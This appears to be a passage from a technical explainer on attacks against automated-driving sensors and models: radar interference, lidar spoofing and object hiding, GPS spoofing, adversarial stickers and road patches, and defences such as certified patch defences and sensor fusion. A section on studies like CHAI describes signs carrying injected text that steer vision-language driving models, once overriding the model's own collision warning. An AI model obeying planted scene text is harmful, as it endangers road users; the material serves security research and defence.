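NHTSA has been less concerned about the opposite error, unexpected braking. On the day it sent Tesla the requests, it closed a 2022 investigation of the problem covering 695,000 Teslas, saying the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

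### Flashing emergency lights

The flashing lights that help people notice a parked police car can make the car harder for a neural network to detect. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *PaniCar* after 16 documented crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. They filmed a car with flashing lights using seven commercial driver-assistance cameras, including a Tesla Model 3's, and ran four widely used object detectors on the recordings.

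A detector gives each object a confidence score, and the software ignores objects that score below a chosen threshold. In the Tesla recording, the scores stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but swung up and down with them on, and the scores from three of the detectors fell below 0.4. In one pair of frames, the same car scored 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on.

In another recording, the scores rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, the same rate as the light's flashes. The glare changed the colours the camera recorded on the car's body, and the effect was strongest in the dark. Adding software that tracks objects from frame to frame did not help. Regular gaps in detection could also defeat a checker that waits for several detections in a row, because each flash might restart the count.

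Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detector, so their experiment does not show what caused the 16 crashes. Driver distraction was already known to be a primary cause. However, NHTSA told the researchers that it knew of driver-assistance systems that had not responded properly to flashing emergency lights.

The researchers' remedy uses one network to remove some of the glare, then runs the original detector beside a copy trained on images with emergency lights. For two detectors, it raised the lowest confidence scores by 0.33. It processed 30 to 50 frames a second, which is fast enough for driving, but a second detector takes computing power that other networks could use.

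### Why another car's radar can drown an echo

Radar works well in fog and darkness, but it has to detect very weak echoes. Suppose a car's radar is used to detect a target at distance R, and an identical radar on another car, also at distance R, points towards the first car. By the time the first car's signal reaches the target, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πR². The target reflects the share that falls on its radar cross-section σ, an area that describes how strongly it reflects. The reflected signal then spreads over a second sphere on its way back.

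The echo therefore weakens with the fourth power of the distance. The other radar's signal makes only one journey, so it weakens with the square. Dividing the strength of the interference by that of the echo gives:

4πR²/σ

If the other radar and a target with a radar cross-section of 10 m² are both 100 metres away, the interference is 4π × 10,000/10, or about 12,600, times stronger than the target's echo. That is a difference of 41 decibels (dB), a scale on which every 10 dB is a factor of ten. Even from 200 metres away, the other radar's signal would be about 3,100 times stronger than the echo from 100 metres.

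The receiver can filter out part of the interference from other radars. Most car radars transmit chirps, short signals whose frequency rises steadily, and compare each echo with the frequency they are transmitting at that moment. If the frequency rises by 10 megahertz per microsecond, an echo from an object 100 metres away returns after 0.67 microseconds and differs from the current transmission by 6.7 megahertz. A chirp from another radar that rises at a different rate crosses the receiver's frequency range briefly and adds a burst of noise. If it rises at the same rate and arrives at the right moment, the difference stays constant, and the radar registers a ghost object.

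A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so 16 times as much noise halves the distance at which the radar can detect a given car.

*Automotive Radar Performance in Environments with Multiple Interference Sources* (Longman, Mardiks and colleagues, 2026) examines what will happen as more cars carry radar. The researchers, who are from General Motors, simulated a six-lane motorway with up to seven radars per vehicle. Their simulation agreed to within about 1.5 dB with experiments using up to 30 interfering radars.

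In light traffic, the radar still detected its target more than 95% of the time. In denser traffic, detection fell below 20% when a large share of vehicles had radar. Detection was worst in medium traffic, because in the densest traffic other vehicles blocked more of the interference. The researchers consider present interference manageable, but the result suggests it could become a problem on future roads.

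They compared four countermeasures:

- Giving radars in different positions on the car separate frequency bands helped, but not enough in dense traffic. It also leaves each radar less bandwidth.
- Transmitting with different polarisations, so that the radio waves vibrate in different directions, suppresses interference by about 15 dB. In the example above, the other radar would still be 400 times stronger than the echo, and reflections can change the polarisation.
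- Random delays between chirps made almost no difference, because the simulated radars already used varied signals.
- Assigning each radar its own combination of times and frequencies worked best and kept detection high even when most vehicles had radar.

The last method needs cooperation between manufacturers and a clock that all cars share, for example from navigation satellites. *FMCW Radar Interference Mitigation based on the Fractional Fourier Transform* (2025) describes how a radar can also act alone by changing frequency when it detects interference.

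A deliberate jammer has the same 41 dB advantage and does not have to keep to the assigned times and frequencies. Countermeasures against crosstalk therefore offer limited protection against an attack. The radar can at least measure the extra noise and report a shorter detection range, so that the car slows down.

### Lidar spoofing and objects that disappear

A lidar measures distance by timing how long a laser pulse takes to return. A reflection from an object 30 metres away arrives after 200 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the measured point by 15 centimetres. An attacker who sends a pulse into the receiver at the right moment can therefore create a point where there is no object.

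Early attacks on lidar created few false points. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports about 60 stable ones on the Velodyne VLP-16, an early rotating lidar. Later attack equipment produced more than 6,000, enough to form the outline of a car or a person.

Hiding a real object from a car's sensors is more dangerous than making them detect a fake one, because the car may not brake at all. *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that hides objects by exploiting a filter in lidars and driving programs, which discards points that seem to lie very close to the sensor. The attackers sent pulses that looked like strong reflections from that close, so the lidar recorded these instead of the real echoes, and the filter then deleted them.

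Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested nine lidars and found that many newer models fire at slightly irregular times, so an attacker can't predict when a false pulse has to arrive. Across five detector designs, this cut the average success rate for making the detector report a nonexistent car from 80–100% to 16–34%. Training data also mattered. The attack still succeeded in 90% and 100% of cases against two versions of one design trained on other datasets, because these versions reported a car from as few as ten scattered points.

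Irregular timing is less effective against attacks that remove objects. An attacker can flood the lidar with pulses so that some arrive before the real echo, whatever the timing. This scatters the points at random and destroys the object's shape. In one outdoor test, five cars disappeared from the detector's output for more than ten seconds.

Some lidars also give their pulses a fingerprint, apparently a particular interval between two pulses, and reject light that doesn't match. On one such model, flooding removed only 2.1% of the points in the affected area. A stronger fingerprint would need more pulses, but eye-safety limits on laser power restrict how many a lidar can send.

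The follow-up study *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* tested whether such attacks work on a moving car. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues placed their equipment beside a private test road, where it automatically tracked an approaching car.

| Study | Lidars tested | Greatest distance | Top speed | Removal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 1 | 10 m | 5 km/h | 92.7% success in removing 90% of an object's points |
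| Sato and colleagues, sensor comparison | 9 | 10 m | Stationary | Five cars hidden for over 10 seconds |
| Sato and colleagues, roadside test | 3 | 110 m | 60 km/h | Pedestrian hidden in at least 96% of measurements until 20 m away |

At 60 km/h, a car needs about 20 metres to stop under hard braking, plus 8 metres for a half-second delay. If a pedestrian became visible only at 20 metres, the car would hit them at about 38 km/h.

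The result for a lidar with fingerprinting is less clear. A more elaborate attack hid the pedestrian in 50% of measurements at 20 to 30 metres, but the detector also missed the pedestrian about half the time at that distance without any attack. The effect was clear only at longer distances. Beyond 50 metres, the detector always found the pedestrian without the attack and never found the pedestrian during it at 60 km/h.

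The high-speed tests measured only what the lidar and detector registered. In a separate test, Autoware drove a small vehicle at up to 5 km/h towards an inflatable car. The vehicle normally stopped 7 metres away, but during the attack it drove into the inflatable car. When the researchers spoofed a wall instead, the vehicle stopped and stayed there until the attack ended.

These experiments show that the attack is physically possible at road speed, but not that it would defeat a commercial robotaxi. The road was straight and flat, the researchers knew the height of the lidar, and Autoware used an older lidar for detection. A robotaxi company may also have additional countermeasures. The researchers describe their equipment as expensive, which further limits the threat.

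Software can do little with lidar points once flooding has scattered them. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) therefore proposes recovering the scene from the full light signal, which the sensor records before reducing it to points.

### False positions

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. If a building reflects a signal and lengthens its path by 30 metres, the measured distance to that satellite can be up to 30 metres too long. The signals travel about 20,000 kilometres and are very weak when they arrive, so even a small transmitter nearby can jam them. A spoofer sends imitation signals that cause the receiver to calculate a false position.

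*Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), a survey of attacks, describes a 2013 case in which false GPS signals drew a yacht off its route, and later attacks on commercial receivers and navigation systems. In a car, false signals may at first cause only a wrong turn, because the car can still follow its lane with cameras or lidar. They are more dangerous if the computer uses the car's GPS position to look up speed limits or to decide whether the car is inside its operational design domain (ODD).

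The car can check a reported position against its wheel speeds and motion sensors. A jump of 20 metres between two readings a tenth of a second apart must be wrong. A slow drift is harder to detect, because motion sensors drift too. If the measured distance is off by 1%, the error reaches 10 metres after a kilometre without satellites.

Many automated cars therefore locate themselves by matching lidar points to a stored map. This protects them from false satellite signals but makes their position estimates depend on the lidar. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) spoofed the lidar of ground vehicles and shifted their estimated positions by more than 4.2 metres, which exceeds the width of a typical lane. All three popular matching programs they tested were vulnerable.

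### What electromagnetic tests cover

Cars also have to work near phone masts, radio transmitters and their own electric motors. UN Regulation No. 10, an older version of which is UNECE's *Regulation No 10 of the Economic Commission for Europe* (2012), sets requirements for this electromagnetic compatibility (EMC). Laboratories measure the interference a vehicle emits, then expose it to radio fields of a set strength and check whether it malfunctions. According to The EMC Shop's *UN ECE Regulation 10*, the immunity requirements cover functions that directly control the vehicle and those that protect occupants and other road users.

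Regulators are still adapting the rules to automated cars. In November 2024 the UN's vehicle forum adopted a revision that updated the immunity requirements and addressed automated driving systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R10* (2024). A follow-up proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R10* (2025), was meant to add missing failure criteria for these systems in the braking test. Without them, laboratories have no common basis for deciding whether an automated car has failed. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/563* (2026) committed the EU to vote for a version of that proposal in March 2026.

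Passing these tests is good evidence that a car can drive past a radio mast safely, but weak evidence that it can withstand an attack. The tests don't use laser light or imitate radar echoes, and an attacker can buy the same sensor, search for the frequency that disturbs it most and shape the signal to produce a particular error. The DriveFI search likewise found hazards that random bit flips had missed.

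*PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) showed that radio waves can disrupt commercial lidars, even though such products normally undergo strict electromagnetic compatibility (EMC) testing. In tests on five lidars, the researchers shifted measured distances by up to 10 centimetres, created more than 16,000 false points on one model and hid an object from 5 metres away.

Some of the attacks exploited the lidar's safety functions. A lidar monitors its temperature and motor, and may discard its data or shut down if the readings indicate danger. Radio interference can falsify those readings. Two models switched off and needed a manual restart even after the interference had stopped, so a driverless car would have to reach a safe place without that lidar. The short range limits the threat, but an attacker could wait beside a traffic light or follow in another car.

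### When sensors disagree

Sensor fusion, which combines data from different kinds of sensors, helps because interference rarely affects all of them equally. A laser aimed at the lidar, for example, does not disturb the radar.

The protection depends on how the car combines the data. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one obstacle in 100 and each report a false one in 1 frame out of 1,000, and their errors are independent:

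| Rule | Missed obstacles | False alarms | Effect of deceiving one sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake if either detects an obstacle | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 500 frames | The car can brake for nothing |
| Brake only if both detect it | About 1 in 50 | 1 in a million frames | The car can miss a real obstacle |

A fusion network learns from training data how to combine its sensors' data, and it may depend heavily on one sensor. When Cao and colleagues removed lidar points but left the camera images unchanged, the detection rates of three networks that combined camera and lidar data fell by 43% to 76%. Developers therefore can't rely on a second sensor alone and have to train and test the network with data from each sensor missing or wrong.

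A majority vote among three sensors has a different weakness. In thick fog, the camera and lidar may both miss a stopped car that the radar detects, and they would then outvote the radar.

Elon Musk argues that conflicting sensors confuse the system and create more risk than relying on one kind, according to 试驾备忘录. The argument has some force for older radars, whose poor angular resolution can make it hard to distinguish a bridge from a stopped car below it. But removing the radar only removes the conflict, and if glare blinds the cameras, the car has lost an independent indication that something is wrong. 快科技 reports that Musk wrote in a private message that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, though he said at the time that no suitable radar existed.

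A better approach is to judge each sensor's condition separately for each direction. A camera facing the sun should count for less in that part of its view. A lidar that receives no usable points from a sector should mark it as unknown rather than clear, because even an empty road normally returns points from its surface. Cao and colleagues developed two checks for such suspicious gaps. The better one detected every attack in their tests and raised a false alarm in 0.02% of normal cases.

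The car often has time to resolve a disagreement between sensors. If only one sensor reports an obstacle 100 metres ahead, a car travelling at 20 m/s that needs 60 metres to stop has two seconds, or about 20 frames, to compare more data. Slowing gently at once extends that time and does little harm if there is no obstacle. If the sensors still disagree when the remaining distance approaches the stopping distance, the car should brake.

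If a sensor stays unreliable, a Level 2 or Level 3 car should warn the driver early and keep slowing while it waits for a response. A driverless car should either continue no faster than its remaining sensors support or try to reach a minimal risk condition.

This caution makes it easy for an attacker to obstruct traffic, since one device beside the road could stop every passing car. Stopping is still safer than driving into a hidden pedestrian, but on a motorway it is also dangerous. Once a car has stopped, remote staff can check the camera images to confirm that the reported wall does not exist. The operator can then send other cars around that stretch of road.

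## Adversarial patterns on roads, signs and vehicles

A few stickers on a stop sign can make a neural network misread it, even if the camera image is sharp and any human driver would recognise the sign. The stickers form an adversarial pattern, which an attacker calculates to push the network towards a wrong answer. The sensors work normally, so checks for glare, jamming or false echoes don't detect the attack.

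### How tiny changes add up

A simple program could detect stop signs by multiplying the brightness of each of an image's 10,000 pixels by a weight and adding up the results. It reports a stop sign if the total is above zero. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and one image scores 50.

An attacker now darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by one brightness level out of 256, and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by one level. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01, but together they lower it by 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. The score falls to −50 and the program no longer detects a stop sign, although a person would see no difference. In general, if every pixel changes by ε in the worst direction, the score changes by:

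ε × (|w1| + |w2| + … + |wn|)

Random noise of the same strength does far less harm because most of its effects cancel out. It would typically move the score by about 0.01 × √10,000, or 1. A network can therefore cope well with noisy images and still fail on a pattern calculated to mislead it.

Neural networks often respond roughly linearly to small changes in their input, even though they are nonlinear overall. Early attack methods used this approximation to find whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the network's error.

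### Why a pattern has to survive the road

A change of one brightness level would be lost in printing, and a camera might not register it. An attacker also can't alter the sky behind a sign. Physical attacks therefore make larger changes to a small area. In the example above, a patch covering 2.4% of the image has 240 pixels, and each would have to change by about 42 levels to lower the score by 100.

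The pattern also has to work while the car approaches, as the sign grows in the image and the angle and light change. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, dealt with this by optimising one pattern over many conditions at once. In general terms, the attacker looks for the pattern δ that minimises:

average over conditions t of L(f(t(x + δ)), y) + λ × size(δ)

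Here x is the image of the sign, t is a condition such as a distance or a viewing angle, and f is the network. L measures how far the network's answer is from the wrong answer y that the attacker wants. The last term keeps the pattern inconspicuous, and λ sets its weight. A pattern that works from only one position has a high average L, so the minimization selects one that works fairly well from everywhere.

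### Stickers, phantoms and road patches

Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers resembling street art on a real stop sign. Their network classified the sign as a 45 mph speed limit from all 15 combinations of distance and angle they tested, up to 12 metres away. They then filmed the sign with a phone from a car moving at up to 20 mph (32 km/h), and the network made the same mistake in 84.8% of the sampled frames.

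The car only carried the phone, and no driving system reacted to the sign. The researchers had built the network themselves, knew its inner workings and cropped the sign out of each frame by hand. When they cropped less precisely, the attack's success rate averaged 70%. A car's software first has to find the sign in the whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) disputed that the stickers would fool networks that do this. Eykholt's group later extended its method to one such detector.

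Nassi and colleagues took a different approach in 2020 with what they called phantoms, which need no calculated pattern. *Ghost Attack* (2026) describes phantoms as brief projections of pedestrians or road signs that a driver-assistance camera mistakes for real objects. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) points out that they look plausible to people too, and that the network does what its developers trained it to do when it reports a pedestrian. Training it to ignore strange patterns would therefore not help much, but measuring depth would, because a picture on the road surface has no height.

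Attackers can also put patterns on the road itself. According to *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020), researchers at Tencent had already used white stickers to make Tesla's Autopilot follow false lane lines where there were no real ones. Sato and colleagues wanted to mislead a lane-keeping system on a road with normal markings, using a patch that looked like a dirty road repair.

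This is harder than causing errors in a sign classifier because the car limits how fast the steering can turn. At 45 mph (72 km/h), one misread frame moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres, so the patch has to cause errors in frame after frame. Each wrong steering command also changes what the camera records next, so the researchers included a model of the car's motion in the optimisation.

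Researchers tested an adversarial road patch on OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, in 80 scenarios made from recorded drives. The patch made the car leave its lane in at least 97.5% of them, after 0.9 seconds on average. Drivers need about 2.5 seconds to react to a hazard, so even an attentive driver would usually react too late.

The researchers tested a real car by injecting a recorded trace of the attack instead of laying a patch on the road. The car hit dummy obstacles in all ten trials, even with its automatic emergency braking on. This is good evidence that false lane data can make a moving car crash, but it doesn't show that a printed patch would produce the same data in traffic.

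### Sign attacks on production cars

Researchers usually design a pattern on a network they can inspect and then try it on other networks, a method called a transfer attack. An attacker would probably have to do the same, because carmakers keep their networks secret. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against one commercial system, but results from one car are weak evidence about others.

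The best evidence comes from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They tested four cars but did not say which of these five models they left out: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. One car could recognise both stop signs and speed limits, one only stop signs, and two only speed limits.

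Wang and colleagues recreated three published attacks that hide a sign from the network, including the one by Eykholt's group. They designed each attack on two networks, which gave six patterns for each type of sign and 30 combinations of pattern and car. They drove past each sign three times and checked whether it appeared on the car's display.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognised the stop sign every time. In the other two, both on the same car, the attack hid the sign in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers. The reported rates were also a poor guide to which attacks would work. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while the method from Eykholt's group, reported at 18.9%, was one of the two that succeeded.

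Several details limit how far these results apply. An attack that worked 63% of the time would fail three times in a row in about one test out of 20, so one combination's failure proves little, although 28 such failures together are convincing. The cars drove at only 5 mph (8 km/h) on the roof of a car park, in sunshine. At that speed, a car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph (48 km/h), so the test cars had unusually long to recognise each sign.

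The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it includes all sales by five brands, although the researchers tested only one model from each of four. Without Toyota, the share would be about 19%.

### How remembering a sign changes the outcome

Wang and colleagues also found that some cars keep a sign in memory after it is hidden. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one second, hid it for a minute and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign and cleared it from memory only after passing its position.

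To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could recognise it. To create a false sign, it has to succeed only once. If a car has m separate chances to recognise a sign and the attack succeeds at each with probability p, the probabilities of success are:

hiding a real sign: p^m

creating a false sign: 1 − (1 − p)^m

| Chances to recognise the sign | Hiding succeeds (p = 50%) | False sign succeeds (p = 50%) |
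|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 3% | 97% |

When Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula to printed patterns they had filmed outdoors, the success rate of the Eykholt group's method fell from 56.8% to 6.6%. The attacker had full knowledge of the target network in these tests.

The formula treats the chances as independent, which probably overstates the protection. A pattern that fools a network at 20 metres is likely to fool it at 15 metres too, since the network and the light are the same. Memory also can't explain all the failures on real cars. The car without memory recognised its stop sign every time, and the car that missed its stop sign under two attacks had memory.

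False signs may be a greater problem than hidden ones because cars can remember signs they have detected. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make posters that cars would mistake for signs. Two unnamed production cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing sign in 97% of passes.

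Of the 121 people who judged such images, 21% saw a real sign in them. 41% thought the images were likely to appear in daily life, so the posters did not blend in especially well. The researchers observed only the cars' displays. They tested braking in simulation, where a false stop sign stopped the car in all ten runs. A production car might instead check the sign against a map or leave the decision to the driver.

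### When a driving model obeys a sign

Driving models that read language may also treat text in the scene as an instruction. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text in images lowered accuracy by 26% on average.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such text could control a vehicle. The researchers used DriveLM, a method in which a language model answers questions about camera images and then chooses an action such as braking or turning. They optimised a sign's wording and colours on one set of road images and tried it on others. They also tested printed signs on a small robotic vehicle with another vehicle blocking its path. The table gives the share of cases in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model InternVL chose the attacker's action.

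| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road images used to design the sign | 6.2% | 81.8% | 29.4% | 54.7% |
| New road images | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL often chose the dangerous action even with no sign present, so the signs had less effect on it than the right-hand column suggests. More worryingly, GPT-4o once wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, then chose to proceed because the sign indicated that this was safe. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked on road images, so bystanders may not understand what a sign is for.

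These results show that general-purpose models can follow text in a scene even when doing so contradicts their own assessment of the danger. The results are weaker evidence about cars on the market. The attackers knew the developer's instructions to the model and could query it as often as they needed. The robot results come from photographs taken by the robot's camera, and no separate obstacle detector could overrule the model. Neither model had special training for driving.

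A model built for driving may be harder to control with text instructions. *GridDriver* (2026) describes one whose planned path changed when researchers altered its text input. Instructions to make impossible turns moved the path slightly sideways but hardly changed its length, so the shape of the road limited the effect.

*ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo in simulation. The attack garbled the text commands, as a faulty speech-recognition system might, and left the camera images unchanged. This significantly worsened the car's path in up to 72% of runs and made collisions more frequent. Simple text-filtering rules removed much of the problem. The model's stated reasoning and its path were only weakly related under attack, so a monitor that reads the reasoning could miss a dangerous path.

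Text can also slow a model down. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) examines text in a scene that makes a robot's model reason for longer. Alpamayo was measured at 10 tokens a second on a small desktop computer. At that speed, 100 extra tokens would delay the plan by 10 seconds. Limiting the length of the reasoning and adding a watchdog timer would contain this attack, provided something else can drive when the model runs out of time.

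Patterns without words can mislead these models too. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026), LMDrive, a language-based driving model, failed in 77.5% of simulated runs with misleading patterns on the road, compared with 11.25% without them. Each run began 5 to 10 metres before the pattern, which left the model little time to recover.

Results for end-to-end planners vary more. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports that a physical patch designed to work in many scenes lowered one planner's driving score by at most 3.3%. The planner did much worse when the researchers altered its images digitally, so the patch's small effect may be due more to the limits of printed patterns than to the network's robustness.

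### Training a network to resist

In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly finds the patterns that most mislead the current network and trains it to give the right answer despite them. The finished network is no larger, so the car needs no extra time or power to run it. According to *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026), this is the most widely used defence, but it makes networks less accurate on normal images.

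Their own method, LAMDA, uses no attacked images. During training, it teaches the network to associate each sign with a written description, such as a red octagon that means stop. The developer removes the language part after training, so LAMDA doesn't slow the car's computer either. Accuracy on normal images rose in seven of eight settings and fell by 0.23 percentage points in the other.

LAMDA helped all four tested networks resist attacks that used shadows, projected light and stickers. The largest gain on German signs was 12.5 points, from 61% to 74% accuracy for one network under shadow attacks. The researchers created the attacks on other networks, so an attacker who designed a pattern specifically for a LAMDA network would probably succeed more often.

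Each of the nine other defences in the comparison made at least one case worse. Compressing the images, for example, raised one network's accuracy against stickers by 8.7 points but lowered it against shadows by 11.8. A carmaker that tests a defence against only one kind of attack could therefore make the car more vulnerable to another.

### What a certified defence guarantees

Many defences fail once an attacker knows how they work. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020), Chiang, Ni and colleagues broke most existing defences that clean up an image before it reaches the network. They then proposed the first defence against patches with a mathematical proof of robustness.

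*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies a later method, PatchCleanser, to German traffic signs. PatchCleanser covers part of the image with a square mask and runs the network on the rest. It uses 36 masks, which overlap so that at least one completely covers a patch wherever it is.

To certify a test image, the developer runs the network with each of the 36 masks and each of the 630 pairs of masks, for a total of 666 runs. If all 666 answers are correct, no single square patch covering up to 2.4% of the image can change the defended network's answer, whatever the patch's content and position. On a sign 60 centimetres wide that fills the image, such a patch is about 9 centimetres across.

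The proof works because a mask that covers the patch removes everything the attacker added. The network then gives the correct answer, and keeps giving it when a second mask covers any other part of the sign. A wrong answer caused by the patch fails this test because it disappears when the second mask covers the patch.

With a normally trained network, the method certified only 4.8% of the test images. A mask in the middle of a speed-limit sign hides the digits, so 30, 50 and 80 look the same. Saxena and colleagues trained the network on masked signs, which raised the certified share to 60.0%. The defended network classified 93.7% of clean images correctly, compared with 99.2% for an undefended network. It would therefore misread about 6 clean signs in 100 instead of 1, which is a serious drawback if attacks are rare.

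The guarantee doesn't cover the other 40% of images, and a car on the road can't check whether it covers a particular sign, because the check requires a clean image and the correct answer. The guarantee also excludes larger patches, several separate stickers that no single mask can hide, and posters that imitate a sign where none exists. The researchers tested the defence only with digital patches.

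The method stops after 36 runs if all the single-mask answers agree, but a difficult or attacked sign can need up to 666. At one millisecond per run, that would take 36 to 666 milliseconds, so the car would recognize signs most slowly when it is under attack.

A dedicated chip could be much faster. ResNet-50, the network used here, needs roughly 2.7 billion operations for an image of this size, so 666 runs take about 1.8 trillion. Tesla's 2019 computer would need about 13 milliseconds at its full rated speed, though real programs don't reach that speed and other networks also use the chip. A car usually has a second or more to read a sign, so it could spread the work over several frames, which makes certified sign reading feasible on current hardware.

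Certifying a complete driving model this way would be too slow for use on the road. Alpamayo needs 99 milliseconds per plan on a workstation GPU, so even 36 runs would take about 3.6 seconds. Faster certified methods exist for small images. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) reports one that took 4.3 milliseconds per image on a single GPU, but it misclassified about one normal image in seven.

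### Comparing with earlier frames and maps

Mu (2024), in *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks*, compares an object detector's latest output with its output from an earlier frame to detect patches that hide objects. Real objects don't usually vanish between two frames, so a sudden disappearance can indicate an attack. The check is fast enough to run while driving. It should work best when another car has been detected for some time and then disappears from the output. If the patch hides a car from the start, there is no earlier detection to compare with.

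Requiring several camera frames to agree would help against false signs that a car recognises only briefly, but a well-designed adversarial poster fools the car from many distances, and so in many frames as the car approaches.

A map provides independent evidence of the speed limit and takes little computing power to check. If the map gives a limit of 120 km/h and the camera reads 5 km/h, the car can slow gently and look for confirmation, such as a work zone or slower traffic. It shouldn't rely on the map alone, because the map may lack temporary signs, which often protect road workers. Wang and colleagues reviewed the websites and manuals of 13 brands with sign recognition and, for 12 of them, found no evidence that the system combined the camera with any other source.

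Signs containing instructions aimed at a language model need a different defence. Burbano and colleagues suggest filtering text in images and training models to resist such instructions, but they did not test either method. A car can't ignore all text, because it has to follow a road worker's sign. A better protection is to limit what text can make the car do. A lidar checker that brakes for any solid obstacle in the lane does not process text, so a sign cannot override it. However, the checker would not stop the car from following a false instruction to turn into an empty but closed road.

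### How practical are these attacks?

There are good reasons to doubt that sign attacks are a practical threat. Most published sign attacks failed on production cars, even at walking pace in good light. *MobilBye* (2019) called earlier sign attacks impractical because they required a deep understanding of the target system and an attacker near the sign. Someone who wants to cause a crash can remove a stop sign, which takes no knowledge of neural networks and affects human drivers too.

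However, the 6.7% success rate is an average over patterns and cars, and an attacker needs only one pattern that works. Two of the six stop-sign patterns succeeded every time on the vulnerable car. An attacker can rent that model and test patterns in private until one works.

The flaw then exists in every car with the same software. If 20,000 cars pass a junction each day and 2% are the vulnerable model, the pattern could affect 400 cars daily. It could affect every car in a robotaxi fleet that runs one version of the software. Human drivers would notice and report a missing stop sign, but they might ignore a few stickers for months. An attacker may not have to visit the road. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes how someone who broke into a printing company's network could hide a false sign in an advertisement, which the company would put on buses and billboards.

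The danger of an adversarial pattern depends on whether a person or another system can correct the car's mistake. A driver supervising a Level 2 system can still read the stop sign and brake, so the attack succeeds only if the driver is also inattentive. The road patch is more dangerous because it takes effect faster than people can react. A driverless car has to rely on a map, another sensor or a separate checker to correct the mistake.

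## Protecting the computer, the model and its updates

An attacker who can change a driving computer's software can make the car brake or steer wrongly on any road, whereas a sticker put on a stop sign to mislead cameras affects only the cars that pass it. If the attacker gets the altered software into an official update, it could reach the whole fleet. A faulty update from the manufacturer can reach just as many cars.

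### Ways into the computer

The UN's cybersecurity rules for vehicles, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), contain a long list of attack methods that carmakers have to consider. Four main routes lead to the driving computer:

| Route | What the attacker needs | Cars at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless links, such as mobile data, Bluetooth and tyre-pressure sensors | A flaw in the software that receives messages | One nearby car, or many if the flaw works over the internet |
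| USB and diagnostic ports | A few minutes in the car, or a device that the owner plugs in | Usually one |
| The circuit board | Time alone with the computer | One, unless it holds secrets that other cars share |
| The update server | Access to the manufacturer's systems, and usually its signing keys | Potentially the whole fleet |

The list also covers employees who misuse their access, owners tricked into loading malware, and parts with weaknesses built in by the time they leave the supplier. An attacker can also do harm by blocking updates, which leaves cars with flaws that the manufacturer has already fixed.

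### Barriers inside the car

The first barrier is secure boot, in which the computer checks every program before running it at startup. The manufacturer calculates a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit, and signs it with a private key. The car holds the matching public key, which can verify a signature but can't create one. An ordinary checksum can catch accidental bit flips but wouldn't stop an attacker, who could calculate a new one for the altered software.

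*Glitching AP4*, by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, describes this chain in Tesla's AI4 computer. The chip holds a hash of Tesla's root certificate and checks the certificate in storage against it. That certificate authenticates an issuing authority, which authenticates the key that signs the firmware. The chip uses that key to verify the first program, and each program then verifies the next.

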